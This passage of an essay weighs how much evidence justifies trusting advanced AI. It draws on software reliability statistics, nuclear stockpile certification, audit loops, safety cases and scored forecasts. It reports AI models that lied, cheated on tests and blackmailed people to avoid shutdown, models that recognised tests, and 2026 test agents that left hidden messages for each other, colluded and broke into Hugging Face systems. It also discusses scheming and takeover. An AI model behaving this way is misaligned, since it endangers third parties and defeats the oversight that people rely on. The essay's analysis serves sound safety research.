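The bottom row applies to the AI with a million clean tests and a billion uses ahead of it. An assessor who started out 50% confident that the AI was perfect can still guarantee only about a 50% chance that it will get through those uses without failing. In the worst case, the AI fails about eight times per billion uses, so a million tests would almost certainly miss a problem that a billion uses would almost certainly expose. To get the risk of failure below 0.1%, the assessor would have to start out about 99.9% sure that the AI was perfect.

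It's hard to see what would justify so much confidence in a system that learned its behaviour from data. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls this an unsolved problem for driverless cars. Part of its answer is to prevent accidents with a simpler system that engineers can verify, as with the warehouse cart.

Researchers have also extended the method to new versions and new environments. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor states what they know about how the failure rates before and after a change are related, and that knowledge limits how much the old record counts. The paper also argues against basing safety decisions directly on the trend in how often test cars need a human to take over. For AI, assessors don't know whether a more capable model will be at least as safe as its predecessor,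 and the method can't establish this because it takes such knowledge as an input.

A more practical idea is to deploy the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start with a small deployment and expand it as the record without failures grows. In the table, a stage one tenth as long as the record carries at most about a 3% risk. Staging limits how many cars are on the road when the first failure happens, but it doesn't change the chance of completing the whole deployment without a failure.

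Driverless cars may need something like this, because *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that developers can't resolve their uncertainty without large-scale deployment, and can't justify large-scale deployment until they resolve it. Developers can get around this by deploying cars in stages, but that doesn't work for a problem that must be solved on the first try.

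### Living without proof, or keeping it simple

Critics of the theory-first standard can find support in flight software, because people have flown for decades on software that nobody has shown by testing to meet the target. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex software has turned out to be extremely reliable, such as that in American telephone switches, which reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. If regulators had insisted on a demonstration by testing, they would have kept a lot of useful and fairly safe machinery out of service.

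An advocate of the standard can reply that aviation succeeds because engineers keep the dangerous parts simple enough to analyse. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, write that formal proofs and accurate reliability calculations are tractable only if engineers design the system with them in mind and limit the number of interacting parts. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend simple designs, small changes from trusted ones, and separate subsystems for safety. A neural network with hundreds of billions of weights is nearly the opposite of such a design.

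The second reading seems closer to the truth, though simplicity has never given engineers certainty. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs did not yet give practically complete assurance for any problem. The critics can fairly claim that people don't need a guarantee when they can survive a failure and learn from it. An airline that loses an aircraft can ground the others while investigators look for the cause.

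The FAA's methods also rest on the assumption that parts fail by accident, and its definition of external events explicitly excludes sabotage. An AI that waits for the right moment to misbehave is more like a saboteur than a faulty part. Backups and simple shutdown mechanisms would still be worth having against such an AI, but their designers would have to plan for deliberate attempts to defeat them, and a record of accidental failures provides little evidence about such attempts.

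## Certifying nuclear weapons without test explosions: margins compared with uncertainty

Engineers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, can't build even a short record of successful use, because the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. The laboratories' directors still write to the government every year about whether the weapons would work and whether the country needs to resume testing. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025) describes the work behind Sandia's letter. At least one weapon of each type goes to a plant in Texas, where engineers inspect and test whatever they can without a nuclear explosion. Three independent teams also look for anything the engineers missed.

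No explosion has confirmed or contradicted any of these letters, so the American experience shows how people can argue for trusting a system they can't fully test, but not how often the argument is right.

### Margin and uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have based much of the argument on quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They divide the weapon's operation into stages, and at each stage they look for a quantity that has to clear a threshold. The margin, M, is the difference between the expected value of that quantity and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the engineers' estimates of the expected value and the threshold might be, taken together.

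Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues wrote *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005) for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They explain the threshold using the spark in a petrol engine. A strong spark and a slightly weaker one both ignite the fuel, and the engine produces about the same power with either. A spark below a certain energy doesn't ignite the fuel. Engineers call this sudden drop a cliff. An engine that runs perfectly may be close to a cliff, and nobody could tell from its power.

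The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is 50 volts, the uncertainty U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and M/U is 3.3, which is comfortable. Suppose the parts age and the engineers become less sure of both voltages, although their best estimates stay the same.

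| Age of the weapon | Voltage supplied | Voltage needed | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 150 ± 10 | 100 ± 5 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 150 ± 20 | 100 ± 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 40 years | 150 ± 35 | 100 ± 20 | 50 | 55 | 0.9 |

After 40 years, the firing system might supply only 115 volts to a detonator that needs 120. Nobody has found a fault, and the weapon may work as well as it did when new, but the engineers can no longer justify saying it will work. They must either raise the voltage, which increases M, or learn more about old parts, which reduces U.

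If U were an absolute limit on the error, any ratio above 1 would be enough, but U is usually only an estimate of the likely error. If errors follow a bell curve and U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 3 leaves about a 0.13% chance of failure. Eardley and colleagues warn that the real curve may have longer tails, because sometimes a part is broken. They mention the Lorentzian curve, whose tails are very long. If U is half that curve's width at half its height, a ratio of 3 leaves about a 10% chance of failure, and reducing that to 0.13% would take a ratio of about 240.

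### What the National Academies found

In 2006 Congress asked the National Academies to evaluate QMU, partly because the government hoped to use it to certify a new warhead without a test. In the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* of its main report, published in 2008, the committee called the method "sound and valuable". QMU had encouraged the laboratories to quantify their uncertainties as well as their margins, and it helped them decide which research to fund and when to replace ageing parts. But the committee also wrote that QMU couldn't certify a weapon on its own and would continue to rely on expert judgment.

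The weakest part was how the laboratories estimated U. They mostly varied the inputs to a computer simulation and looked at how much the output changed. This can't reveal errors from anything the simulation leaves out, and the committee noted that important processes might be missing without anyone knowing. Only experiments can show how far a simulation is from reality. The committee saw no clear way, even with good experiments, to estimate the simulation's error for an experiment that nobody had done yet.

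It also said the laboratories needed better ways to combine uncertainties. Suppose the detonator has ten sources of uncertainty of 5 volts each. If they might all push in the same direction, U is 50 volts and M/U is 1. If they are independent, they partly cancel, so U is √(10 × 5²), or about 16 volts, and M/U is about 3.2. The same measurements can therefore make the weapon look marginal or perfectly acceptable, depending on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

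The laboratories defined U differently. According to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Livermore used one standard deviation in 2007 and Los Alamos used two, so a weapon that scored 3 at Livermore would have scored 1.5 at Los Alamos.

Another of the committee's complaints matters more for AI. Two batches of devices can each give any one device a 90% chance of working, but for different reasons. In the first batch, sloppy manufacturing makes one device in ten faulty, so someone who uses two devices has a 99% chance that at least one will work. In the second, the devices are identical and there is a 10% chance that the design is wrong. Either they all work or none do, so using a second device doesn't help. Copies of an AI model are like the identical devices because they share the same weights. If a developer is 90% sure that a model's values are good and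 runs a million copies, there is a 10% chance that all million are bad, rather than a near certainty that about 100,000 are.

M/U also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. The committee found that the laboratories' list of critical stages was incomplete. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that the laboratories had applied QMU to just one measure per warhead in the 2007 assessment, and that a Sandia representative said the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". Engineers who increase one margin may also reduce another without noticing. For example, extra plutonium can make a weapon more certain to work but less safe in an accident. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers strictly forbade a model to cheat during training, it became more likely to sabotage work.

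### Later reviews

The government acted on some of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, had asked for an agreed description of QMU before the National Academies did. The laboratories later got a joint policy with common definitions, according to GAO's web page for *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). Another National Research Council committee concluded in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), from ten years of finding and fixing problems, that the country could keep its weapons reliable without test explosions as long as it kept paying for the work.

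The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), covers the weapons' plutonium, which its own radioactivity damages over time. It reports that tests before 2010 found no change that mattered to a weapon's performance, but later tests found some, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. JASON judged the changes gradual and too small to cast doubt on the weapons today. It defines a plutonium core's lifetime as the age at which the loss of margin becomes unacceptable, and expects the laboratories to have new estimates of M and U for every type of weapon by 2030.

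JASON also gives the theory-first side some support. It warns that statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes are risky, and it wants predictions based on a scientific understanding of how plutonium ages. But it also asks for more experiments to accompany the theory, and for factories that could make new cores if the predictions are wrong.

### What the laboratories have that AI developers don't

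The laboratories can draw on 1,054 test explosions according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, or about 1,200 according to the National Academies. These tests included the event that the engineers need to predict, and some of them failed, which helps to locate the cliffs. AI developers can easily run more tests than that in a minute, but an equivalent record would have to cover systems that had a real chance to take over the world, including some that did. Nobody could compile that record, because nobody would survive the takeover.

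Eardley and colleagues suggested using the archive to measure how often the experts are wrong. After informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that about 24 tests, or about 2%, had confounded the people who planned them, as Castle Bravo did. They hadn't checked the records, and they thought the figure was probably too high for modern weapons. They considered even 2% acceptable, because the missiles and command systems fail more often than that. A developer of superintelligence could hardly accept it, because it is twenty times the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example and a failure could do harm that a bomb failing to go off would not.

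The laboratories also have established physics, though not a complete theory. Their simulations contain four "knobs", adjustable numbers that stand in for processes nobody fully understands, and scientists tune them until the simulation matches old tests. The committee described the knobs as the largest gap in the science of nuclear explosions but still endorsed the method. That endorsement is a problem for anyone who wants a full explanation before trusting a system. It offers AI developers little reassurance, however, because weapons scientists know from the physics around the knobs which quantities matter and roughly where the thresholds are. In the persona selection model, nearly everything is a knob, including the weight that a network gives each character before training.

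The laboratories also try not to change the weapons much. When parts wear out, engineers rebuild them as closely as possible to the original specifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. For a new warhead, the committee wanted a design "close" to ones that had worked in tests, preferably between two of them. It also wanted any changes to move the design away from the cliffs, and M/U to be above "3 or so". It acknowledged in the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* that the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness. The laboratories used QMU extensively to design the new warhead and plan its certification, but Congress refused to fund the programme for 2008.

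It may become harder to keep warheads close to tested designs. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once and government plans to start work on new concepts. AI developers do nearly the opposite of what the committee advised. They build each new model to be more capable than any they have tested, which brings models closer to being able to do serious harm. They also can't rely on small changes having small effects, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o praise Nazis.

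### Looking for a margin in a network's values

To apply QMU to values, a developer would need something to measure and a level at which failure begins. One possible measure is the probability that a model makes a bad choice, which Jones and colleagues tried to forecast in 2025. Suppose the highest acceptable probability is one in 10,000 and the forecast for the worst query is one in 10 million. The margin, M, is then three factors of ten. Their forecasts of harmful answers were off by an average of 1.7 factors of ten. If we use that average as the uncertainty, U, then M/U is about 1.8. To reach a ratio of 3, the forecast would have to be about one in a billion.

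This calculation is possible today, but it leaves out most of what people are worried about. The forecasts assume that real queries resemble the test queries, so U doesn't include uncertainty about how the model would act when given a kind of opportunity it has never had. Some of the forecast errors were enormous, which suggests that their distribution has long tails. Somebody also chose the limit of one in 10,000 without anyone having found a cliff there in the network.

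In experiments in 2026, Nadaf strengthened certain patterns of activity inside an ordinary model, and it began to give harmful answers. These results suggest a measurement more like the detonator's voltage. Researchers could gradually strengthen such a pattern, note the level at which the model starts to give harmful answers, and compare it with the level in normal use. The difference would be a margin in the engineers' sense, and researchers could measure it on a model too weak to hurt anyone.

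However, the cliff may move when the type of prompt changes. One of Dubiński and colleagues' models rarely gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation but often did when the prompt asked for Python code. A margin measured in conversation would have been worthless for the prompts asking for code, and a real chance to seize power may differ from conversation far more than those prompts do. There may also be several cliffs, since removing a similar pattern in another experiment eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. Finally, a capable AI might recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a detonator needs the same voltage whether or not it is being tested.

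Neither Jones and colleagues nor Nadaf proposed a level at which an AI would start to seize power. Amram's score for hidden intentions doesn't provide one either, because the models that scored higher did no more harm than usual. A developer who monitors numbers like these is in much the same position as OceanGate, which had strain gauges on its submersible but didn't know which reading meant danger. A standard based on margins requires less than the theory-first standard, but it still requires enough theory to determine what to measure and where failure begins.

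It would be easier to define a margin for what an AI can do. Testers can check whether a model can break out of an enclosed computer system, and a developer could deploy only models that fall well short. But that margin shrinks as models become more capable. By the time an AI is able to take over, there is no margin left, and people have to rely on the AI's values.

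## Weaker standards proposed for AI: bumpers, safety cases and scored predictions

Some people at Anthropic hope to get an AI's values right without a theory or a known margin. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher there, described the plan in 2025 in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. The title refers to the bumpers along the gutters of a bowling lane, which let even a badly aimed ball reach some of the pins. Bowman thinks AI developers should likewise accept that they are not good at giving an AI the values they intend, and concentrate on catching bad results before they do serious harm.

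### Train, audit, rewind

The developers begin with a base model and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest. They audit it several times during fine-tuning, each time with many methods, such as examining its internal activity and prompting it outside the usual user-assistant conversation. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training data or the scoring, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change something and train again. When they no longer find warning signs, they release the model but keep monitoring it, and if they see a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. Anthropic did a small version of this with Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks, and adjusting the fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

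Bowman hypothesizes that the audits will probably stop finding problems after a fairly small number of rounds of the loop, and that a model that reaches this point is very likely to be aligned. Developers can see whether the audits stop finding problems, but they can't directly observe whether the model is aligned.

Suppose a fraction b of training attempts produce a misaligned model, the audits miss such a model with probability m, and aligned models always pass. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

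bm / (bm + 1 − b)

Bowman wants about half a dozen audits and monitors, because no single one is reliable enough. If each of six misses half of all misaligned models, and they miss independently, then m, the share that all six miss, is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. If one misaligned model in ten has a property that defeats all six, and the misses are independent for the rest, m is about 11%.

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model | Chance that a passing model is misaligned, six independent audits | The same, with a shared blind spot |
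|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 12% | 51% |

A clean audit can therefore be good evidence or almost worthless, depending on how often training goes wrong. A developer whose first nine attempts fail and whose tenth passes has reason to think it is in the bottom row. The formula also treats m as fixed, but m may rise because each round of retraining favours models in which the audits can't find faults. Bowman acknowledges both problems. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the audits could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, but an unlucky developer with only two or three of them might get a dangerous model after a handful of rounds.

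Bowman would check how good the audits are by having researchers deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them through. This is a sensible test, but it would take many models. If 20% of attempts go wrong, m must be below about 0.4% to bring the chance in the table under 0.1%. By the 3/n rule from flight software, that means building about 750 misaligned models and catching all of them. The result would still depend on whether deliberately misaligned models resemble accidentally misaligned ones. Bowman calls this evidence indirect because models can be misaligned in so many ways.

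He acknowledges that the plan largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", and he expects developers' understanding to look more like today's machine learning than today's aerospace engineering. He claims that, for AI systems of roughly human ability, building and testing bumpers will get developers to any achievable level of confidence sooner than a deep science of alignment would. He doesn't claim that this is enough confidence for so dangerous a technology. An advocate of the theory-first standard could accept all of that and conclude that nobody should build the systems yet.

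The plan also does not cover superintelligence, where the one-try problem is most severe. Bowman expects both parts of the hypothesis to start failing once systems are well beyond people at reasoning, since the loop may not converge and a clean audit may be weak evidence of alignment. He hopes human-level AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then, but the plan leaves open what would justify trusting later systems.

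### As well as people know each other

Carlsmith asks how well people would have to understand an AI's psychology before they could comfortably give it a chance to take over the world. He distinguishes understanding it about as well as people understand other humans from understanding it well enough to give it that chance safely. He thinks the second standard is the one that really matters, but he separates the two because some people talk as if the main problem with AI systems were that they aren't human.

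Carlsmith isn't sure that the human standard is very hard to reach, at least for an AI about as intelligent as a person. He expects that developers will soon test AI systems far more extensively than anyone tests people for even the most sensitive jobs. They can also reshape an AI's psychology in ways no employer can reshape an employee's. For an AI much more intelligent than people, he thinks the natural comparison is with a human who had become equally intelligent, and nobody has experience with such a human.

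The human standard is also lower than it sounds. People trust a surgeon or a pilot partly because other people can stop them and the harm they can do is limited. The citizens considering Bob would be giving him an army and permanent control of the country, which few people would give even to a close friend. Bowman's audits might well show that an AI is as trustworthy as a good employee. That would be a considerable achievement, but a good employee doesn't normally have the power to disempower everyone.

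### How reassuring is the trend?

If Bowman is right about convergence, audits should find less wrong with AI models as developers gain experience. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks this happened in 2025. His January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". In early 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied and cheated on tests, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says didn't age well.

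His main evidence comes from automated audits. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Simple remedies worked surprisingly well. After Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at behaviour like blackmail, the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero.

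The models might have improved only because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic investigated and found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. When the company removed it, the model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the improvement. This was a real check on his view and the result supported it, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

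Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, improving a model's alignment would be like improving its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He thinks people can leave that problem to a model if they can build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He thinks they can check its work because it is in their own field.

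One reader replied that science works partly because different researchers make different mistakes and correct one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, like the identical devices in the nuclear example. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would catch results that arose by chance, but not an error that every copy shares.

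Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, he agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. But alignment could be as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme, and he thinks the success so far does little to rule out the harder case. Nobody has yet had to oversee a system too clever for people to follow. Developers have seen AI systems behave well for the wrong reasons, but only in cases that were easy to detect, because the systems wrote down their bad reasoning or revealed it in invented scenarios.

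Hubinger also gave probabilities in advance, which few people in this dispute have done. At the beginning of 2024 he listed three ways in which models might become misaligned and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem. He gave 5–10% to training on text alone, 10–15% to later training that accidentally selects a bad character, and 20–25% to heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps. Nearly two years later he had lowered the first to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text had not developed goals of their own. He thought developers had barely begun the third kind of training, so he could infer almost nothing from the lack of trouble from it.

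A clean record is strong evidence against dangers that would have shown up by now, but very weak evidence against dangers that would only appear later. Leike and Hubinger almost entirely agree about what has happened so far, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty lies ahead.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, adds that alignment can improve and still not keep up with the rising stakes. He illustrates this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs show his impressions rather than data. For example, if the stakes grow tenfold from one generation of AI to the next and the failure rate only halves, expected harm grows fivefold. He also rejects the idea that AI could take over alignment research from this point on, because he expects the work to need many rounds of experiments.

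Barak's most contested claim is that there is a gap between how aligned models look and how aligned they are, "but it is not an unbounded gap". He told commenters that testing and monitoring miss things but aren't useless. His main reason for the claim is that researchers have seen no very significant scheming or collusion, which lets them use some models to monitor others. Commenters replied that companies keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

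This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases in ways auditors can detect and in 1% in ways they can't. Training could eliminate the detectable misbehavior and either reduce the rest or leave it unchanged, and the audit results would be the same. To limit how much misbehavior could be going undetected, researchers have to measure what audits miss, for instance by testing them on deliberately misaligned models. Barak doesn't provide such a measurement, but the commenters have no evidence that the undetected share is large, and several of them said only that nobody can tell.

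Another commenter raised a problem with the trend itself. On this view, a model will scheme only if it has the wrong goals, resists correction, can get past its safeguards, and understands its situation well enough to plan, so the rate of scheming is the product of those four probabilities. If three of them rise from 10% to 90% while the fourth stays at one in a million, the rate goes from one in a billion to about seven in ten million, which is still too low for an audit to detect. If the fourth then rises too, scheming becomes common almost at once. Barak wasn't sure he accepted this breakdown, but it suggests that developers should track the four probabilities as well as the overall rate.

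Some experts have become much more optimistic anyway. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple, who had led the effort to put AI behind mathematical guarantees, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He rejects the one-try problem, arguing that developers can fail many times and still be fine because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly have a decisive advantage over everyone else. But even the low end of Dalrymple's new estimate, 5%, is fifty times the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example. Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible, told companies that they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk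 people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Writing the argument down

Whatever evidence a developer has, others should be able to check how it supports the decision to go ahead. Companies in several industries use a safety case to make this possible. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) defines one as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The paper sorts the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that AI advisers who have earned people's trust vouch for it.

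The first kind is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as systems improve. A commenter on Barak's post pointed out that OpenAI's published safety reports still relied on what the models couldn't do, not on evidence that monitoring would catch them. Anthropic's researchers have sketched what might replace it. They imagined developers who can't rule out that their model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests, or undermine monitoring. The researchers thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and asked for a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

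Breaking the argument into steps helps reviewers find weak steps. A safety case that relies on several safeguards also needs evidence that they fail independently, because the experiments with flight software showed that independence shouldn't be assumed.

Anthropic has since written a misalignment safety case for a real model. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says that reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the company had shown the risk to be very low. Anthropic has promised similar reports for every future model that advances the frontier. Most AI companies have not had critics check their work in this detail, but the reviewers were judging a model that few people thought could take over the world.

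In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that it hopes to develop into safety cases for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not what happens once people use the model. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. They should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity, a reason that advocates of the theory-first standard could also give.

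The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He approves of most of it, including having staff write down how the project might go wrong and letting individual managers veto it. But he doesn't think doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, which, like M/U, covers only the failures somebody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because the attempt itself is evidence about the AI's values.

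A safety case can rest on a theory, a proof, a test record or a safety margin, so requiring one doesn't settle how strict the standard should be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A case for a coding assistant that works under supervision gives little evidence that the same model would be safe running a company's servers by itself, so a developer who widens its use has to make the case again.

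### Smaller steps

Bowman has to extrapolate from audits, Leike from a trend, and a theorist from ideas formed in a world without superintelligence. The essay that described every alignment plan as a step in the dark concludes that developers can make their evidence more likely to carry over to the next system, or make that system less different from the last.

In the earlier formula p = (1 − t)r, both methods raise t, the probability that results carry over. But splitting a big step into small ones doesn't automatically reduce the total risk. Suppose one large increase in capability has a 10% chance of producing a system that behaves unexpectedly. Ten small increases with a 1% chance each have almost the same total, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Small steps help because people are more likely to recover from a surprise when the system is only slightly beyond one they know how to contain. If they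 can recover from nine out of ten surprises, and find the cause each time before continuing, the chance of an irreversible failure falls to about 1%.

OpenAI's stated policy is similar. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company takes incremental steps and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". When OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, it kept much of the work on them paused until it could move that work to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a model, research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company keeps the model off the live internet and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, the company relies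 more on the model's alignment.

This separates two kinds of step that people often confuse: a more capable model, and the same model with more freedom to act. A developer who changes only one at a time is more likely to work out what went wrong. But a very capable model may gain more freedom on its own, and then the developer has taken both steps unintentionally.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed industry-wide caps on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The caps could change as people came to trust the safety methods more, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system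 if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. They don't say who would enforce the caps.

They would base the caps partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of 1.85 in the scaling example corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.4. A model with that perplexity is about as uncertain as someone guessing between six equally likely words. Perplexity has the advantage of depending only on loss, which developers can forecast better than almost anything else about a model. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within the cap and still produce a much more dangerous model. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

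### Predict, score, then step

Together, these ideas form a standard that is weaker than the theory-first one but still definite. Before training each generation of AI, the developer would record forecasts of the new model's behavior, including in situations that no earlier model has faced, and give each a probability. Outsiders would score the forecasts afterwards. For its next model, the developer could then make only changes as large as those for which its forecasts had already been accurate. If they had been accurate when training compute doubled, for example, it could double the compute again but not increase it tenfold.

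Each of the following covers part of this standard, but none combines recorded forecasts, outside scoring and a limit on the next step that depends on the scores. Soares wanted researchers to identify edge cases in advance and to have competing models of how AI minds change with scale. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had not made concrete predictions that anyone could score. Hubinger wants researchers to get very good at predicting how a training method will generalise, and to build as much of a "buffer" as possible around the values they are aiming for, so that stray influences in training can't easily push a model off course. OpenAI recorded forecasts of some of GPT-4's abilities before it finished training. The idea of limiting the next step comes from Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already ties stronger safeguards to set levels of capability.

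How much could such a record justify? Suppose a developer has forecast eight generations correctly and has no other evidence. Laplace's rule, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula from the section on flight software, gives

(8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 9/10

for the ninth. A one in ten chance of being wrong is a hundred times the 0.1% threshold. To reach that threshold on the record alone, the developer would need 998 correct generations, which at two a year would take 499 years.

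The rule also assumes that the ninth generation is like the first eight. If the ninth is the first one able to take over the world, a sceptic could count zero relevant successes, and the rule would then give 1/2. Neither 9/10 nor 1/2 is obviously right. The answer depends on how much the ninth generation resembles the others, and judging that requires some understanding of what makes AI systems behave as they do. On a related question, Carlsmith thinks that one success with a system that had a real chance to take over would be meaningful evidence for the method behind it, but that each later leap to new dangers would still be a separate try.

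A safety margin can make up for a short record of forecasts. If the forecast for the ninth generation has a 10% chance of being wrong, and only one wrong forecast in a hundred would lead to something irreversible, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The developer would need separate evidence for the one-in-a-hundred estimate. If the developer relies on containment, and the wrong forecast was that the model couldn't break out, both protections fail together.

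Better forecasts help too, because Laplace's rule counts successes and ignores how hard they were to predict. Suppose one theory of AI values gave each of eight observed results an 80% probability and a rival theory gave each 40%. The results then favour the first theory by 2⁸, or 256 to 1. Someone who initially gave the first theory a 10% chance and the rival 90% should now give the first about 97%. A developer wouldn't have to wait eight generations for eight results, because it could record dozens of forecasts for each model, as long as they didn't all depend on the same assumption. It shouldn't get credit for forecasts that every theory would have made, because those don't favour one theory over another.

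Forecasts of good behaviour can't distinguish the two theories that matter most for safety: that an AI is aligned, and that it is behaving well only until it can win. Both predict the same record, so the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however long that record gets. To separate the theories, researchers have to find something that the two predict differently and that can be tested before the AI can win. This might be what interpretability tools will show inside the AI, or how small models will behave when researchers have given them hidden goals. Hubinger wants more experiments on small models of this kind for much the same reason, since they let researchers check their methods where they know the right answer.

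A developer would also need a rule for wrong forecasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods, which failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. That is a sensible response, but if the developer in the example made a similarly wrong forecast for its ninth generation, Laplace's rule would put the chance of success for the tenth at 9/11, or 82%, nearly doubling the expected failure rate from 10% to 18%. Adding the failure to the tests wouldn't lower that rate unless the developer could also explain why the forecast was wrong and use the explanation to get the next one right.

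## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of learning from failure

In 2026 AI developers had to explain several of their own wrong forecasts. The most serious concerned a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Many copies of the models ran as agents, each working on a task for a long time without human help. OpenAI meant to keep every agent cut off from the others and from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

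### A repair that lasted about a day

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mostly from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

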